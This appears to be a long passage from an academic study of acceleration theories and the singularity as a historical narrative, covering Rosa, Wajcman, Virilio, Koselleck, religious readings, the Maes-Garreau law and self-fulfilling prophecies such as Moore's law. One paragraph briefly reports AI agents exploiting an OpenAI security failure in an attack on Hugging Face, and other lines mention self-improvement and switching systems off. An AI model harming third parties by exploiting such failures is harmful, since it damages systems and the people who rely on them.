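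These examples show only that the growth in activity cancelled out the gain in speed, which by Rosa's own formula leaves the pace of life unchanged. He offers two further explanations for feeling more rushed. People may do several things at once, such as cooking while vacuuming, and new devices may bring new activities that take extra time, as the video recorder did. He admits that both explanations are hard to test with time-use studies.

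### The circle and its motors

Rosa connects the three kinds of acceleration in a circle. New technology changes how people work and live together. Their skills and habits go out of date sooner, so they do more each day to keep up. Being short of time, they look for faster technology, and the circle starts again. For instance, when one firm answers customers by email on the same day, customers come to expect this from its rivals, whose employees then want phones that let them reply on the train. Rosa compares these people to someone standing on "slipping slopes", who slides down unless they keep moving.

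This is a feedback loop like the one Good described, but each cycle passes through human beings, so it cannot run faster than people change their habits. A singularity would require machines to get around that limit. In *Accelerating into the singularity*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes a version of the speed explosion from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in which a society of artificial minds lives in a simulation running ten times faster than real time. Carrigan leaves aside whether this would work and asks why the idea appeals to people under late capitalism.

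The circle does not explain why the office worker failed to stop at ten emails. Rosa therefore adds three outside motors, each of which mainly drives one kind of acceleration:

- **Economic:** under capitalism, a firm that produces faster than its rivals earns more until they catch up, so firms keep investing in faster technology.
- **Cultural:** people who no longer count on an afterlife try to fit more experiences into this one, which raises the pace of life.
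- **Structural:** law, science, business and politics have become separate specialised fields, and each keeps producing changes to which the others have to adjust.

Rosa said in an interview that modern capitalist societies have to grow, speed up and innovate every year to maintain their institutions (Torres and Rosa 2021). For example, if workers produce 2 per cent more per hour each year while sales stay the same, employers need about 18 per cent fewer hours of work after ten years. To keep everyone employed on the same hours, the economy has to grow by 2 per cent a year. A country could instead shorten the working week, so the pressure to grow is strong, but growth is not the only solution.

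### Frenetic standstill

Rosa accepts that some things do not speed up. Illnesses take time to heal, the Amish avoid much modern technology, and too many cars produce a traffic jam. Some people slow down deliberately to go faster later, like a manager who rests at a monastery. Rosa also includes here political moratoria that give people time to solve a problem blocking further development. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits this description, since the company used the time to strengthen its safeguards and then restarted its largest training run.

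Rosa concludes that no opposing trend matches acceleration, because in his view every slowdown is a remaining limit on speed, a side effect of acceleration, a reaction against it or a condition for more of it. This makes the theory hard to refute. For example, airline passengers now cross the Atlantic more slowly than they could on Concorde, but Rosa could class that as a limit or a reaction. A fair test would require specifying in advance which slowdowns would count against the theory.

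Hartmut Rosa's most distinctive idea is the "frenetic standstill", in which change speeds up while society loses any sense of direction. He argues that slow-changing institutions once gave change a direction, because stable laws and predictable careers let people plan and invest for decades. In his view, acceleration now wears these institutions away, and without them people respond to one short-term demand after another.

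A company might, for example, switch back and forth between central and local management. Over twelve years, it makes two changes if it switches every six years and six if it switches every two. In both cases it ends up organised as it began, but in the second its employees have lived through three times as much change.

Kurzweil, by contrast, expects the changes to add up. He forecasts 20,000 years of progress in a century, assuming that each year's changes build on the last. A count of new products or reorganisations cannot show whether he or Rosa is right, because it would be equally high in either case. Testing their views requires a measure of whether changes add up to progress. Computation per dollar has risen for more than a century, so computing has not stood still. Child mortality worldwide has also roughly halved since 2000, which counts against a standstill in society as a whole.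 Rosa's idea of a standstill fits politics better, because voters disagree about what progress would be.

### Who is in a hurry

The sociologist Judy Wajcman, in *Pressed for Time* (2015), objects that theorists of acceleration write about an abstract person, while real people differ greatly in how rushed they are. The share of Americans who say they always feel rushed rose from 25 per cent in 1965 to 35 per cent forty years later. But diaries in which people record what they do show that Americans' free time increased over roughly the same period. Diaries from nineteen countries show a similar pattern. Average working hours in the United States stayed about the same, and in France and Germany they fell because governments deliberately reduced them.

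Wajcman explains part of the puzzle by looking at how working hours are distributed as well as at the average. If ten people each work 40 hours a week, and later five work 55 hours and five work 25, the average is unchanged but half of them have much less free time. Managers and professionals are especially likely to work very long weeks, and they also strongly influence public discussion.

Households have changed even more than individuals. If the husband in one couple works 45 hours for pay and the wife none, while both partners in another work 38, the second couple averages seven hours less per employed person. But as a couple they work 31 hours more for pay, and they still have to cook and look after the children. Women carry most of this extra burden. Counting paid and unpaid work, employed mothers typically work five hours a week more than fathers and 19 hours more than mothers without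 jobs.

Parents also expect more of themselves. American mothers and fathers spend more time with their children than earlier generations did, yet 47 per cent of employed mothers and 18 per cent of mothers without jobs feel that it is too little. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny adds that being busy has become a sign of status, as leisure was a century ago. He found no general increase in how densely people pack activities into a day, which counts against Rosa's suggestion that people squeeze in more. Wajcman accepts Gershuny's point about status but notes that many managers work long hours because they fear for their jobs.

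Wajcman's evidence is strong against the idea that devices make everyone hurry. Two parents can own the same phone, and the one who organises the family's week will still feel more rushed. The evidence is less decisive against Rosa, who also denies that technology alone makes time scarce. The diaries miss much of the work of planning and remembering, as Wajcman points out, and these figures stop around 2010, before most people had smartphones. But she shows that feeling rushed is poor evidence for faster technological change, since the feeling can come from a second job or a new idea of what good parents do.

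### Speed as power

The French theorist Paul Virilio was more interested in who gains from speed. *Speed and Politics* (Virilio, 2006), first published in French in 1977, treats speed as the main force in history, ahead of class or wealth. In a passage quoted in *Dromocratic teletopy and status of man*, he says that power depends first on speed and that "every society is dromocratic". "Dromocratic", from the Greek for a race, means that whoever controls movement rules.

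Virilio took his main examples from war. City walls once delayed attackers long enough for defenders to respond. *Virilio, War, and Technology* explains that missiles and aircraft removed this protection and the time it gave for deliberation. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take ten to fifteen minutes. If officers need ten minutes to confirm an attack, a president has about 20 minutes to decide in the first case and at most five in the second. A government with so little time has a reason to hand part of the decision to a machine, even if nobody thinks the machine has better judgement.

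Late in life, Virilio turned to the emotions that go with speed. In *Virilio's Parting Song*, Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019) report that he came to speak of a "cult of speed", in which talk of progress hides fear.

Virilio's argument works well for missile defence and share trading, where being a second late can mean losing. It is weaker as a theory of all history. The United States had much faster weapons and transport than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, who won by making the wars last. Rosa also points out that Virilio concentrates on technical acceleration, which is only one of the three kinds.

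### Experience and expectation

Historians have asked when people began to expect the future to differ from the past. Zantvoort notes that Rosa built on the work of the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. In *Futures Past*, Koselleck used the term "space of experience" for what people remember or have learned from others, and "horizon of expectation" for what they hope for, fear or plan.

Two hundred years ago, peasants made up as much as 80 per cent of the population in many parts of Europe. They expected their children's lives to resemble their own. New techniques spread so slowly that people could adopt them without giving up what they already knew. In the eighteenth century, the idea of progress led people to expect a future on earth unlike anything that had happened before. Koselleck argues that expectation has moved further and further from experience ever since. Faster change also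 leaves people less time to gather new experience before conditions change again.

The growing gap makes forecasting harder. Koselleck argued that a forecast gets its probability from experience. Turgot, a minister of Louis XVI, knew that the English had executed Charles I and urged reforms that might save his own king from the same fate. He could learn from their case because the two monarchies were similar enough. But nobody can predict the whole future from experience, because events can always turn out differently.

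Defenders of the trajectory argument use a long record of acceleration to predict a time when that record will no longer help. The record could consistently indicate when that time will come without showing what happens afterward, but the date is hard to determine. Koselleck retells a joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already on the horizon, and a listener looks up "horizon" and finds that it is a line that retreats as one approaches it. The end date of von Foerster's population curve has similarly moved further into the future.

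### A future without a past

The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon thinks the singularity breaks the connection between experience and expectation altogether. In *History Begins in the Future* (2018), he calls it the best example of "unprecedented change", in which something comes into existence with no earlier condition it could have developed from. He contrasts this with the view of history that Europeans inherited from the Enlightenment.

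| | Developmental history | Unprecedented change |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Fulfils something already present in the past | Brings something with no origin in the past |
| Change | One subject, such as humanity, passes through stages | A new subject replaces the previous one |
| History as a whole | One continuous development | A series of breaks |
| Examples | Nation-building, votes for women | Artificial intelligence, mind uploading |

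Campaigners for women's suffrage wanted to extend a right that some people already had. Machines more intelligent than their makers would break with this kind of history, because humans would no longer be its main subject. The change would also be sudden. Simon (2020) observes that modern utopias were to be achieved gradually, while today's dystopias take the form of a sudden event.

Simon complains that historians make new things look familiar by finding precedents for them, such as medieval automata for modern robots. In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) similarly argues that historians who trace human influence on the planet back thousands of years weaken the case for urgent action on climate change, because the danger no longer seems new.

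In Simon's terms, Kurzweil's view is developmental, since his law describes one continuous process from early chemistry to the merger of humans and machines. Vinge's view is closer to unprecedented change, since he expects superhuman minds to replace humans as the main actors.

If Vinge's version is right, forecasters can still extrapolate up to the break. They have past data on chips and AI models, and trends in price or performance can hold for some years. Beyond the break, even the units of measurement may stop making sense. For example, METR's time horizon is a length of human working time, so it cannot rank machines on tasks that no person could complete. Forecasters also cannot tell from a curve that a break is coming, because the machines' scores could rise just as smoothly if people stayed in charge. The evidence for a break has to come from an argument about causes, such as Good's,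 and from tests of whether those causes are operating.

Simon's account does not supply that evidence. He uses "unprecedented" to describe how people perceive a future change, whether or not it happens, and such perceptions can fade. Rosa describes how early railway passengers felt they had reached the limits of the human body, and some became ill from watching the landscape rush past. Later passengers learned to look into the distance, and many people now find trains restful. AI may come to seem familiar too, particularly because language models learned from human writing and so have some connection to the past.

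Simon also has trouble keeping his breaks unprecedented, because he makes sense of the next one by treating earlier history as a series of similar breaks. Someone could then list those breaks and measure the intervals between them, which would lead back to Kurzweil's milestone chart and the problem of choosing the events.

### Accelerationism

Most theorists of acceleration worry about it. But Rosa noticed that resistance to it had usually failed, and that what he called the "Techno Generation" had decided to embrace acceleration, as the Italian Futurists had when they celebrated cars and machines before the First World War. Accelerationists turned this attitude into a political programme.

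In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a process that drives itself, dissolves human institutions and finally leaves humans behind. He welcomed this outcome. In his essay "Meltdown" (1994) he called it a "technocapital singularity".

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek proposed a left-wing version of accelerationism in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013). They wanted to take over the technologies capitalism had produced and use them to automate work and plan the economy. They rejected Nick Land's belief that capitalism's speed alone would bring about a singularity. In their view, capitalism moves fast but only within its own limits, and it holds back unprofitable technologies.

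The critic Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its current name in 2010, argued in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that its supporters overlook what speed means for workers. Suppose a warehouse worker has to collect 100 items an hour to keep up with her scanner, and her employer raises the target to 120. She now has 30 seconds for each item instead of 36, but she is no closer to a life beyond capitalism. This is a serious problem for Land, who expected liberation, if any, to come from acceleration itself. Williams and Srnicek can reply that they want machines to do her job and society to share the gains. But how society shares them depends on political decisions rather than on faster technology.

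## The singularity as a story about history

Land and his left-wing critics disagreed about what speed would bring, but both described the present as one stage in a history that had a direction. Several scholars read the singularity itself as this kind of narrative. Unlike a forecast, which can extend a curve without telling a story, a narrative needs a hero, a direction, a turning point and an ending that gives the earlier events their meaning.

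In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) finds that futurists in popular writing about the singularity address humanity as a whole instead of particular classes or nations, describe a momentous journey, and present the tipping point ahead as inevitable. He calls this story a myth, meaning that people keep retelling it because it stirs their hopes and fears, not that it is false.

Telling history as a story that ends in the singularity raises a logical problem. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians often describe events in terms of what happened later. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because the name depends on how long the war lasted. Danto objected to philosophers who describe the past in the light of a future they have not seen. Someone who calls the first molecules the beginning of the road to the singularity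 does the same. That description can be correct only if the singularity happens, so it cannot be evidence that the singularity will happen.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what carries information in each.

| Epoch | What carries the information | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | The beginning |
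| 2. Biology | DNA | The direction becomes visible |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells | The hero's ancestors, then the hero |
| 4. Technology | Designs for machines and programs | The hero gains new powers |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | The turning point, in 2045 |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout space | The ending |

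Humanity appears very late in this history, in roughly the last ten minutes of Sagan's one-year calendar, but Kurzweil still makes it the hero. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, quotes him on "humanity's millennia-long march toward the Singularity", which he says has become a sprint. People in those millennia were not working towards the Singularity, and their history looks like a march only if one assumes in advance that it leads there.

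Goode asks which humans the story is about. The rich might merge with machines in 2045 while other people could not afford to, so a turning point described as humanity's would exclude most humans.

Because humans merge with machines in the fifth epoch, humanity remains the hero of the story. If machines replaced people instead, the same events could read as a tragedy. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted replacement in *Mind Children* (1988), but he called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny", so in his version humanity would have descendants even if the species died out.

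In *The Technological Singularity*, Stephens (2015) calls Kurzweil's curve a "totalizing metanarrative", a single story that claims to explain all of history. Such a story has to leave a great deal out. Kurzweil's version follows the one branch of life that leads to people who build computers, but most living things never developed brains, and bacteria still outweigh all animals by about 35 to one. A biologist could tell the history of life as the lasting success of bacteria, with intelligence as a minor side branch.

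### Technology as salvation

The best-known reading of the singularity as a story compares it with Christian hopes of salvation. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers inherited a religious purpose from the Middle Ages, when monks began to think that the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. Francis Bacon made the connection explicit in 1620, when he wrote that people had lost their innocence and their power over nature in the Fall, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences could partly repair the second. Noble traced this hope through to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

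Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found three elements in both:

- a feeling of alienation within the present world;
- a desire for a heavenly new world;
- the transformation of human beings, so that they can live there in purified bodies.

Moravec's book has all three elements of Geraci's pattern. He described the human body as a limitation, imagined a life inside computers, and explained step by step how a machine might scan a brain to move a person there. Vinge's 1993 essay fits the pattern much less well, because he expected the human era to end and promised no one a place in what would follow. Geraci's pattern therefore describes some believers in the singularity but not the idea itself.

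In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same promises in current talk about AI: technology will repair a broken world, prolong the body's life and free the mind from the body.

The scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2021), in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, notes that the Book of Revelation lists signs that will announce the end, as Kurzweil lists technical milestones. Both promise victory over death. But Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, while Vinge and Kurzweil hold that nobody can see past the singularity. Christians also traditionally expect God to judge how each person has lived, whereas the singularity is supposed to make immortality available to everyone alive. The nearest Christian equivalent is the Universalist belief that God will save all of humanity. Kurzweil grew up in the related Unitarian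 church, but Krüger warns against making much of this, because writers from other backgrounds promise the same thing.

### From Teilhard to Kurzweil

To show that one idea came from another, and not just that the two are alike, a historian has to find people who passed it on. Krüger can identify such people for the end of Kurzweil's story.

The chain begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and fossil hunter who died in 1955. He thought evolution was moving towards ever greater consciousness. It had produced life and then thought, and human minds would grow more closely connected until they converged on an "Omega Point", which he identified with God. Stephens adds that Teilhard favoured genetic engineering and foresaw a worldwide communications network.

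In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler took up Teilhard's Omega Point in a book on cosmology, identifying it with the final state of a universe that eventually collapses. Tipler later argued that life has to spread through the whole universe and survive as computer simulations, and that information processing will become infinite at the end. He sees the technological singularity as a small event on the way to this final state. Krüger reports that Kurzweil then adopted Tipler's idea of a fully colonised universe and made it his sixth epoch.

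Tipler's version requires the universe to collapse, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up, which is evidence against a collapse.

Krüger also traces the belief in accelerating progress to the Enlightenment, but his evidence for this link is weaker. He quotes Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome, who wrote that progress had been "infinitely slow in the beginning" and had then gathered speed. But Gibbon was describing the past, and he did not share Kurzweil's expectation of a happy ending. His sentence continues with ages of ascent that end in "a moment of rapid downfall".

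### What a religious origin can prove

In "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued more directly that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith, without sufficient evidence or argument. They compared the singularity with Christian miracles, because both are important events, distant in time, that the believer has not seen. Although they did not claim that the singularity won't happen, they argued that its believers had neither a sound proof nor good observations, so the belief would rest on faith even if it turned out to be right.

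In 2012 this was a fair criticism of people who were certain of the singularity. It is much less fair to someone who gives it a probability of 20 per cent, which requires some evidence but not proof. The observations have also improved, and people can now argue about METR's measurements rather than only about faith, though the measurements do not show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

The usual reply to Noble, Geraci and Krüger is that a forecast can resemble religion and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Critics such as the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it reminded them of Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot beginning would have left behind, and most of their colleagues accepted the theory on that evidence,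 regardless of Lemaître's religion.

Krüger partly accepts this, since he writes that his article does not judge whether the singularity is technically feasible. But he also concludes that it is "a cultural rather than a technological idea", which a study of its cultural origins cannot establish.

Supporters can also state the argument without the story. The five steps of the trajectory argument contain no hero and no happy ending. Kurzweil calculated his date of 2045 from the price of computation, so dropping his first three epochs and the sixth would not change it.

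The religious reading is more damaging to the promises people attach to the argument. Even if a machine can design better chips, immortality would still require biologists to understand ageing, or engineers to copy a mind into a computer in a way that preserves the person. Supporters who treat all of these as a single development are relying on the religious story rather than the argument.

Motives also matter when a forecast depends on someone's judgement. If a researcher says only that human-level AI feels about 25 years away, readers have no calculation to check, and it is reasonable to ask whether a hope of living to see it influenced the estimate.

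### The Maes-Garreau law

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that many of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared them with the predictors' ages. According to Krüger, the date nearly always fell at about the time the predictor would turn 70.

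Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). The law says that most favourable predictions about future technology are due to come true within the lifetime of the person who makes them. The latest date within that lifetime is the Maes-Garreau point, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

In a strict version of the law, closer to what Maes saw, the predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this version on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's expected year of death. Only 12 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of that year. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around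 the expected death, about nine would have done so by chance. An excess of three is too small to support the law.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test on a later version of the same data. Under the strict law, someone aged 30 who expects to live to 80 should predict that AI will arrive in about 50 years, and someone aged 70 should predict about ten. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time would then be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age explained about 0.03 per cent of the variation.

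The weaker version, that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, is harder to reject but proves less. If a 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 thinks AI is 20 years away, for whatever reason, her date falls within her lifetime without any wishful thinking. To show wishful thinking, a researcher would have to find that people who expect to die sooner also predict earlier dates, and there is almost no sign of such a correlation.

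AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life, while human-level AI alone would not. This would reconcile Maes's observation with the later tests, but nobody kept her data.

Krüger also repeats the 2012 study's mistaken finding that experts and non-experts made nearly the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

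Armstrong then sorted the predictions again. Among researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad range of human abilities, 54 per cent of the predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. Those working on general AI may have chosen the field because they already thought it was close, or their careers may have made them hopeful. The error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, because that test needs only ages and dates.

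### Potato chips after the singularity

In Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, the journalist Annalee Newitz recalled meeting an enthusiast who claimed that, after the singularity, eating potato chips would cause ecstasy. Newitz compared this with Sunday-school pictures of Heaven, which show better versions of everything people already like. The enthusiast imagined better senses and snacks, but did not ask how people would live together or what new problems they would face.

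Newitz took penicillin as an example of how powerful technologies really work. It cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria evolved resistance, and Newitz concluded that people ended up just as vulnerable as before. That conclusion goes too far, because the American death rate from infectious diseases fell by about 8 per cent a year between 1938 and 1952, as the first antibiotics came into use, and has never returned to its old level. The example of industrial Manchester is stronger. Early reformers had hoped machines would free the poor from hard labour, but in the 1840s Friedrich Engels found workers living in filth and pollution around the factories.

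The complaint applies to the enthusiast, but other believers have had definite political ideas. Good (1962) imagined that American and Soviet ultraintelligent machines might merge into a world government and keep the peace. He gave them the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" The young Yudkowsky wrote in his "Singularitarian Principles" around 2000 that anyone who wanted godlike powers had to want them for everybody. Both proposals are politically naive, but they do imagine a new social order.

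Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, found three stories about the future among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. She studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and calls the stories Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. All three lead to a grand cosmic destiny and belong to the liberal tradition, but they differ on who or what makes history.

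People in the movement have held different views about what shapes the future, and these views can lead to different actions. Robert Ettinger, who in the 1960s began the campaign to freeze the dead, appealed to individuals to take charge of their own survival. In the 1990s a Californian group called the Extropians made "spontaneous order" one of their principles, meaning that free exchange would produce a better future than any plan. Writers on superintelligence often assume that the first machine to reach a certain level will decide what happens to everyone. A follower of Ettinger would sign a contract with a freezing company, an Extropian would oppose regulation, and someone who fears the first superintelligence might want governments to supervise its builders.

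### What science fiction supplies

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames science fiction for much of the confusion. Novelists take ideas from engineers, who themselves grow up reading novels, so both can come to treat a fictional machine as a likely one. Grba accepts that stories can serve as thought experiments, but not as valid forecasts, because novelists write them to entertain. He adds that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure a machine's "level", and that predictions of a unique event cannot be checked against earlier cases.

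The last point is correct, but it counts equally against anyone who confidently predicts there will be no singularity. Grba also spends much of his article on people's failings, from bad prose in science fiction to fraud by a cryptocurrency dealer who supported research on AI risks. Those failings don't show whether a machine can improve its own design.

His most useful suggestion is a test he takes from another critic. Readers can replace "superintelligence" or "singularity" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" and see whether the sentence still means the same. "Superintelligence will solve all our problems" means much the same as "A miracle will solve all our problems", so it is a poor forecast. The substitution does change the meaning of Good's definition, because that definition specifies an ability that engineers could look for.

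Science fiction has also offered alternatives to the inevitable ending. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people become afraid that machines will overtake them and give up advanced technology. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a handful of travellers wake after 50 million years and find the Earth empty. They have the same evidence but disagree about how humanity's story ended. Some think that humanity died out, but one insists that "extinction" is an absurd word for people who had become too intelligent to understand.

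### From 2045 to the present tense

For decades writers placed the singularity in the future. In 2026 some of the most powerful people in technology began to say that it had arrived. Altman moved towards this claim in stages. In January 2025 he posted that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side", and in June he wrote in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon". By July 2026 he was saying that everyone was in the singularity.

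Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had declared in January 2026 that people had entered the singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates a post by Musk with the same message to only a few weeks before Altman's statement. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The table lists these claims with the replies The Week collected, and matches each to the nearest of Sandberg's nine meanings where one fits.

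| Speaker | Claim | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | The singularity has arrived | Unclear, since he offered no definition |
| Hassabis | Humanity is in the foothills | A transition that still lies ahead |
| Altman | "We are now in the singularity", on one exponential with no tipping point | Accelerating change |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia | Talk of a singularity and conscious AI is "made up" | Conscious machines, which none of the nine requires |
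| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | It has not come and won't come this decade | A new form of society, with growth beyond human control |
| Bostrom | AI shows the "first stirrings" of self-improvement | Intelligence explosion |

Most of these people's claims are compatible. Huang and Altman could both be right, since today's machines could lack consciousness while progress is exponential. Altman and Marcus agree that there will be no single moment of arrival, but Altman infers that people are already in the singularity, and Marcus that they may never be able to point to one.

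The singularity's arrival cannot be dated in Altman's sense of the word, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. A quantity that doubles every two years will always grow as much in the next two years as it has in all the time before. Altman similarly wrote in his essay that progress looks vertical to someone facing forward and flat to someone facing back. An engineer could have said this in 1990, when computers were also improving exponentially. If steady exponential growth is all the word means, people have been in the singularity for as long as the growth has lasted.

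Marcus chose tests that people can apply now. He expects a singularity to bring material abundance and to put technological growth beyond human control. Neither has happened, and he notes that people could still switch the systems off, although greed mostly keeps them from doing so. He also cites employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. Such cases show that AI is not yet good enough for those jobs, but they are weaker evidence about AI research, where a few hundred capable systems could matter more than any number of customer-service jobs.

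Bostrom compared the transition to falling into a black hole. A traveller can cross the event horizon, beyond which nothing can return, without noticing any change. By this comparison, ordinary life could continue after a point of no return, so the ordinariness of life is not evidence for or against having passed it. No one has an equation for locating that point in AI, as physicists do for the horizon of a black hole.

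Religious movements have similarly gone from predicting an event to claiming that it has already begun out of sight. The American preacher William Miller convinced many thousands of people that Christ would return by October 1844. When nothing visible happened, some of his followers concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. The comparison is only partly fair to Altman, because he spoke before Kurzweil's dates had passed and after several years of rapid progress that anyone could observe. But both he and those followers of Miller claimed that the great event had begun, even though the world looked much as it had before.

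The story can also change how people describe particular incidents. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, warned that readers who expect machines to catch up with humans will take the attack on Hugging Face for an awakening. They saw it instead as a gross security failure at OpenAI. The two readings overlap, since the failure did so much damage only because the agents were skilled enough to exploit it, but neither the skill nor the failure required an awakening.

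Bostrom's test is more specific than Marcus's. He says that current systems cannot keep learning from experience, so working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If a future model carried what it learned from one project to the next, his main reason for saying that self-improvement has barely begun would disappear. Marcus could still reply that people can switch the model off.

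## How expectations of a singularity change what people do

People who predict an imminent singularity influence the investors, engineers and politicians who listen to them. A performative expectation is a forecast that helps to bring about or prevent what it predicts, because people who believe it arrange money, work and rules around it. The American sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

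### How a false belief becomes true

Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is bankrupt. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans, which it can sell in a hurry only at 70 per cent of their value. If depositors withdraw $50 million, the bank has to sell loans worth $43 million to raise the missing $30 million. It then has $42 million in loans but still owes $50 million, so the rumour has become true. If depositors withdraw less than about $32 million, the bank survives, so the rumour comes true only if enough depositors believe it.

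Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned of a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof that he was right. Merton's main real-world examples concerned racial prejudice. American trade unions excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of them took work that employers offered during strikes. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, which suggests that exclusion had caused the behaviour the unions used to justify it.

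In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) defines the term more strictly. A different belief must lead to a different outcome, and at least some of the people must think their belief merely reflects the facts. Driving on the left in Britain does not qualify, since drivers know they do it only because everyone else does.

### Why engineers aim at the expected speed

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to technology in *Knowing Machines* (1996), arguing that steady technical trends persist partly because engineers and others believe they will. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer builders broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise. A typical estimate was tenfold every five years, or a doubling every 18 months.

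The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer told MacKenzie how he had used an estimate of future chip speed. He decided that his machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work in parallel.

The forecast also limited designers' ambition. A machine faster than the forecast would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers and their financiers could use the expected rate to judge how much risk was reasonable. Without it, some companies might have tried for less and others for more, and progress would probably have been less regular.

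A trend can continue in this way even if the people involved dislike it. Managers may mechanise a factory reluctantly because they expect their rivals to mechanise. MacKenzie also mentions people who feared that more accurate missiles would make a nuclear first strike attractive. They often did not oppose the missiles, because they assumed that no treaty could stop accuracy from improving, and their silence helped it to keep improving.

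MacKenzie did not claim that every prophecy fulfils itself. Many widely believed predictions about technology fail, and the properties of materials partly determine which trends people can keep going.

### The chip industry's roadmap

MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had studied what caused Moore's law, but historians have since done so. Christophe Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes the law as a tool that Moore used to guide research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which Moore had co-founded, could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established a national roadmap for chip technology, and later an international one, to set the direction and pace of innovation.

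The roadmap divided one forecast into many targets. If each part of a chip shrinks to 70 per cent of its old length and width, it takes up 49 per cent of its old area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many parts fit. The makers of lenses, light-sensitive chemicals and etching machines all had to be ready for the smaller size by the same date. The roadmap marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, which showed researchers where to concentrate.

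*What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody in IEEE Spectrum, explains why companies wanted such an agreement. They depend on each other's work but cannot see all of each other's plans, and a common target lets each prepare anyway. Even chief executives are largely locked into the law, because they believe their suppliers and rivals are. A 1998 collection edited by Disco and van der Meulen similarly attributes the law's success to companies, scientists and governments judging their own and each other's work by it.

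By Biggs's definition, the roadmap was more like driving on the left than a bank run, because the people who wrote it knew they were coordinating. Outsiders can more easily make the mistake he describes and see the curve as a law of nature. Kurzweil took the curve as an example of how all technology evolves. If some of its regularity came from an agreement among companies, it gives less reason to expect similar curves in fields without such an agreement.

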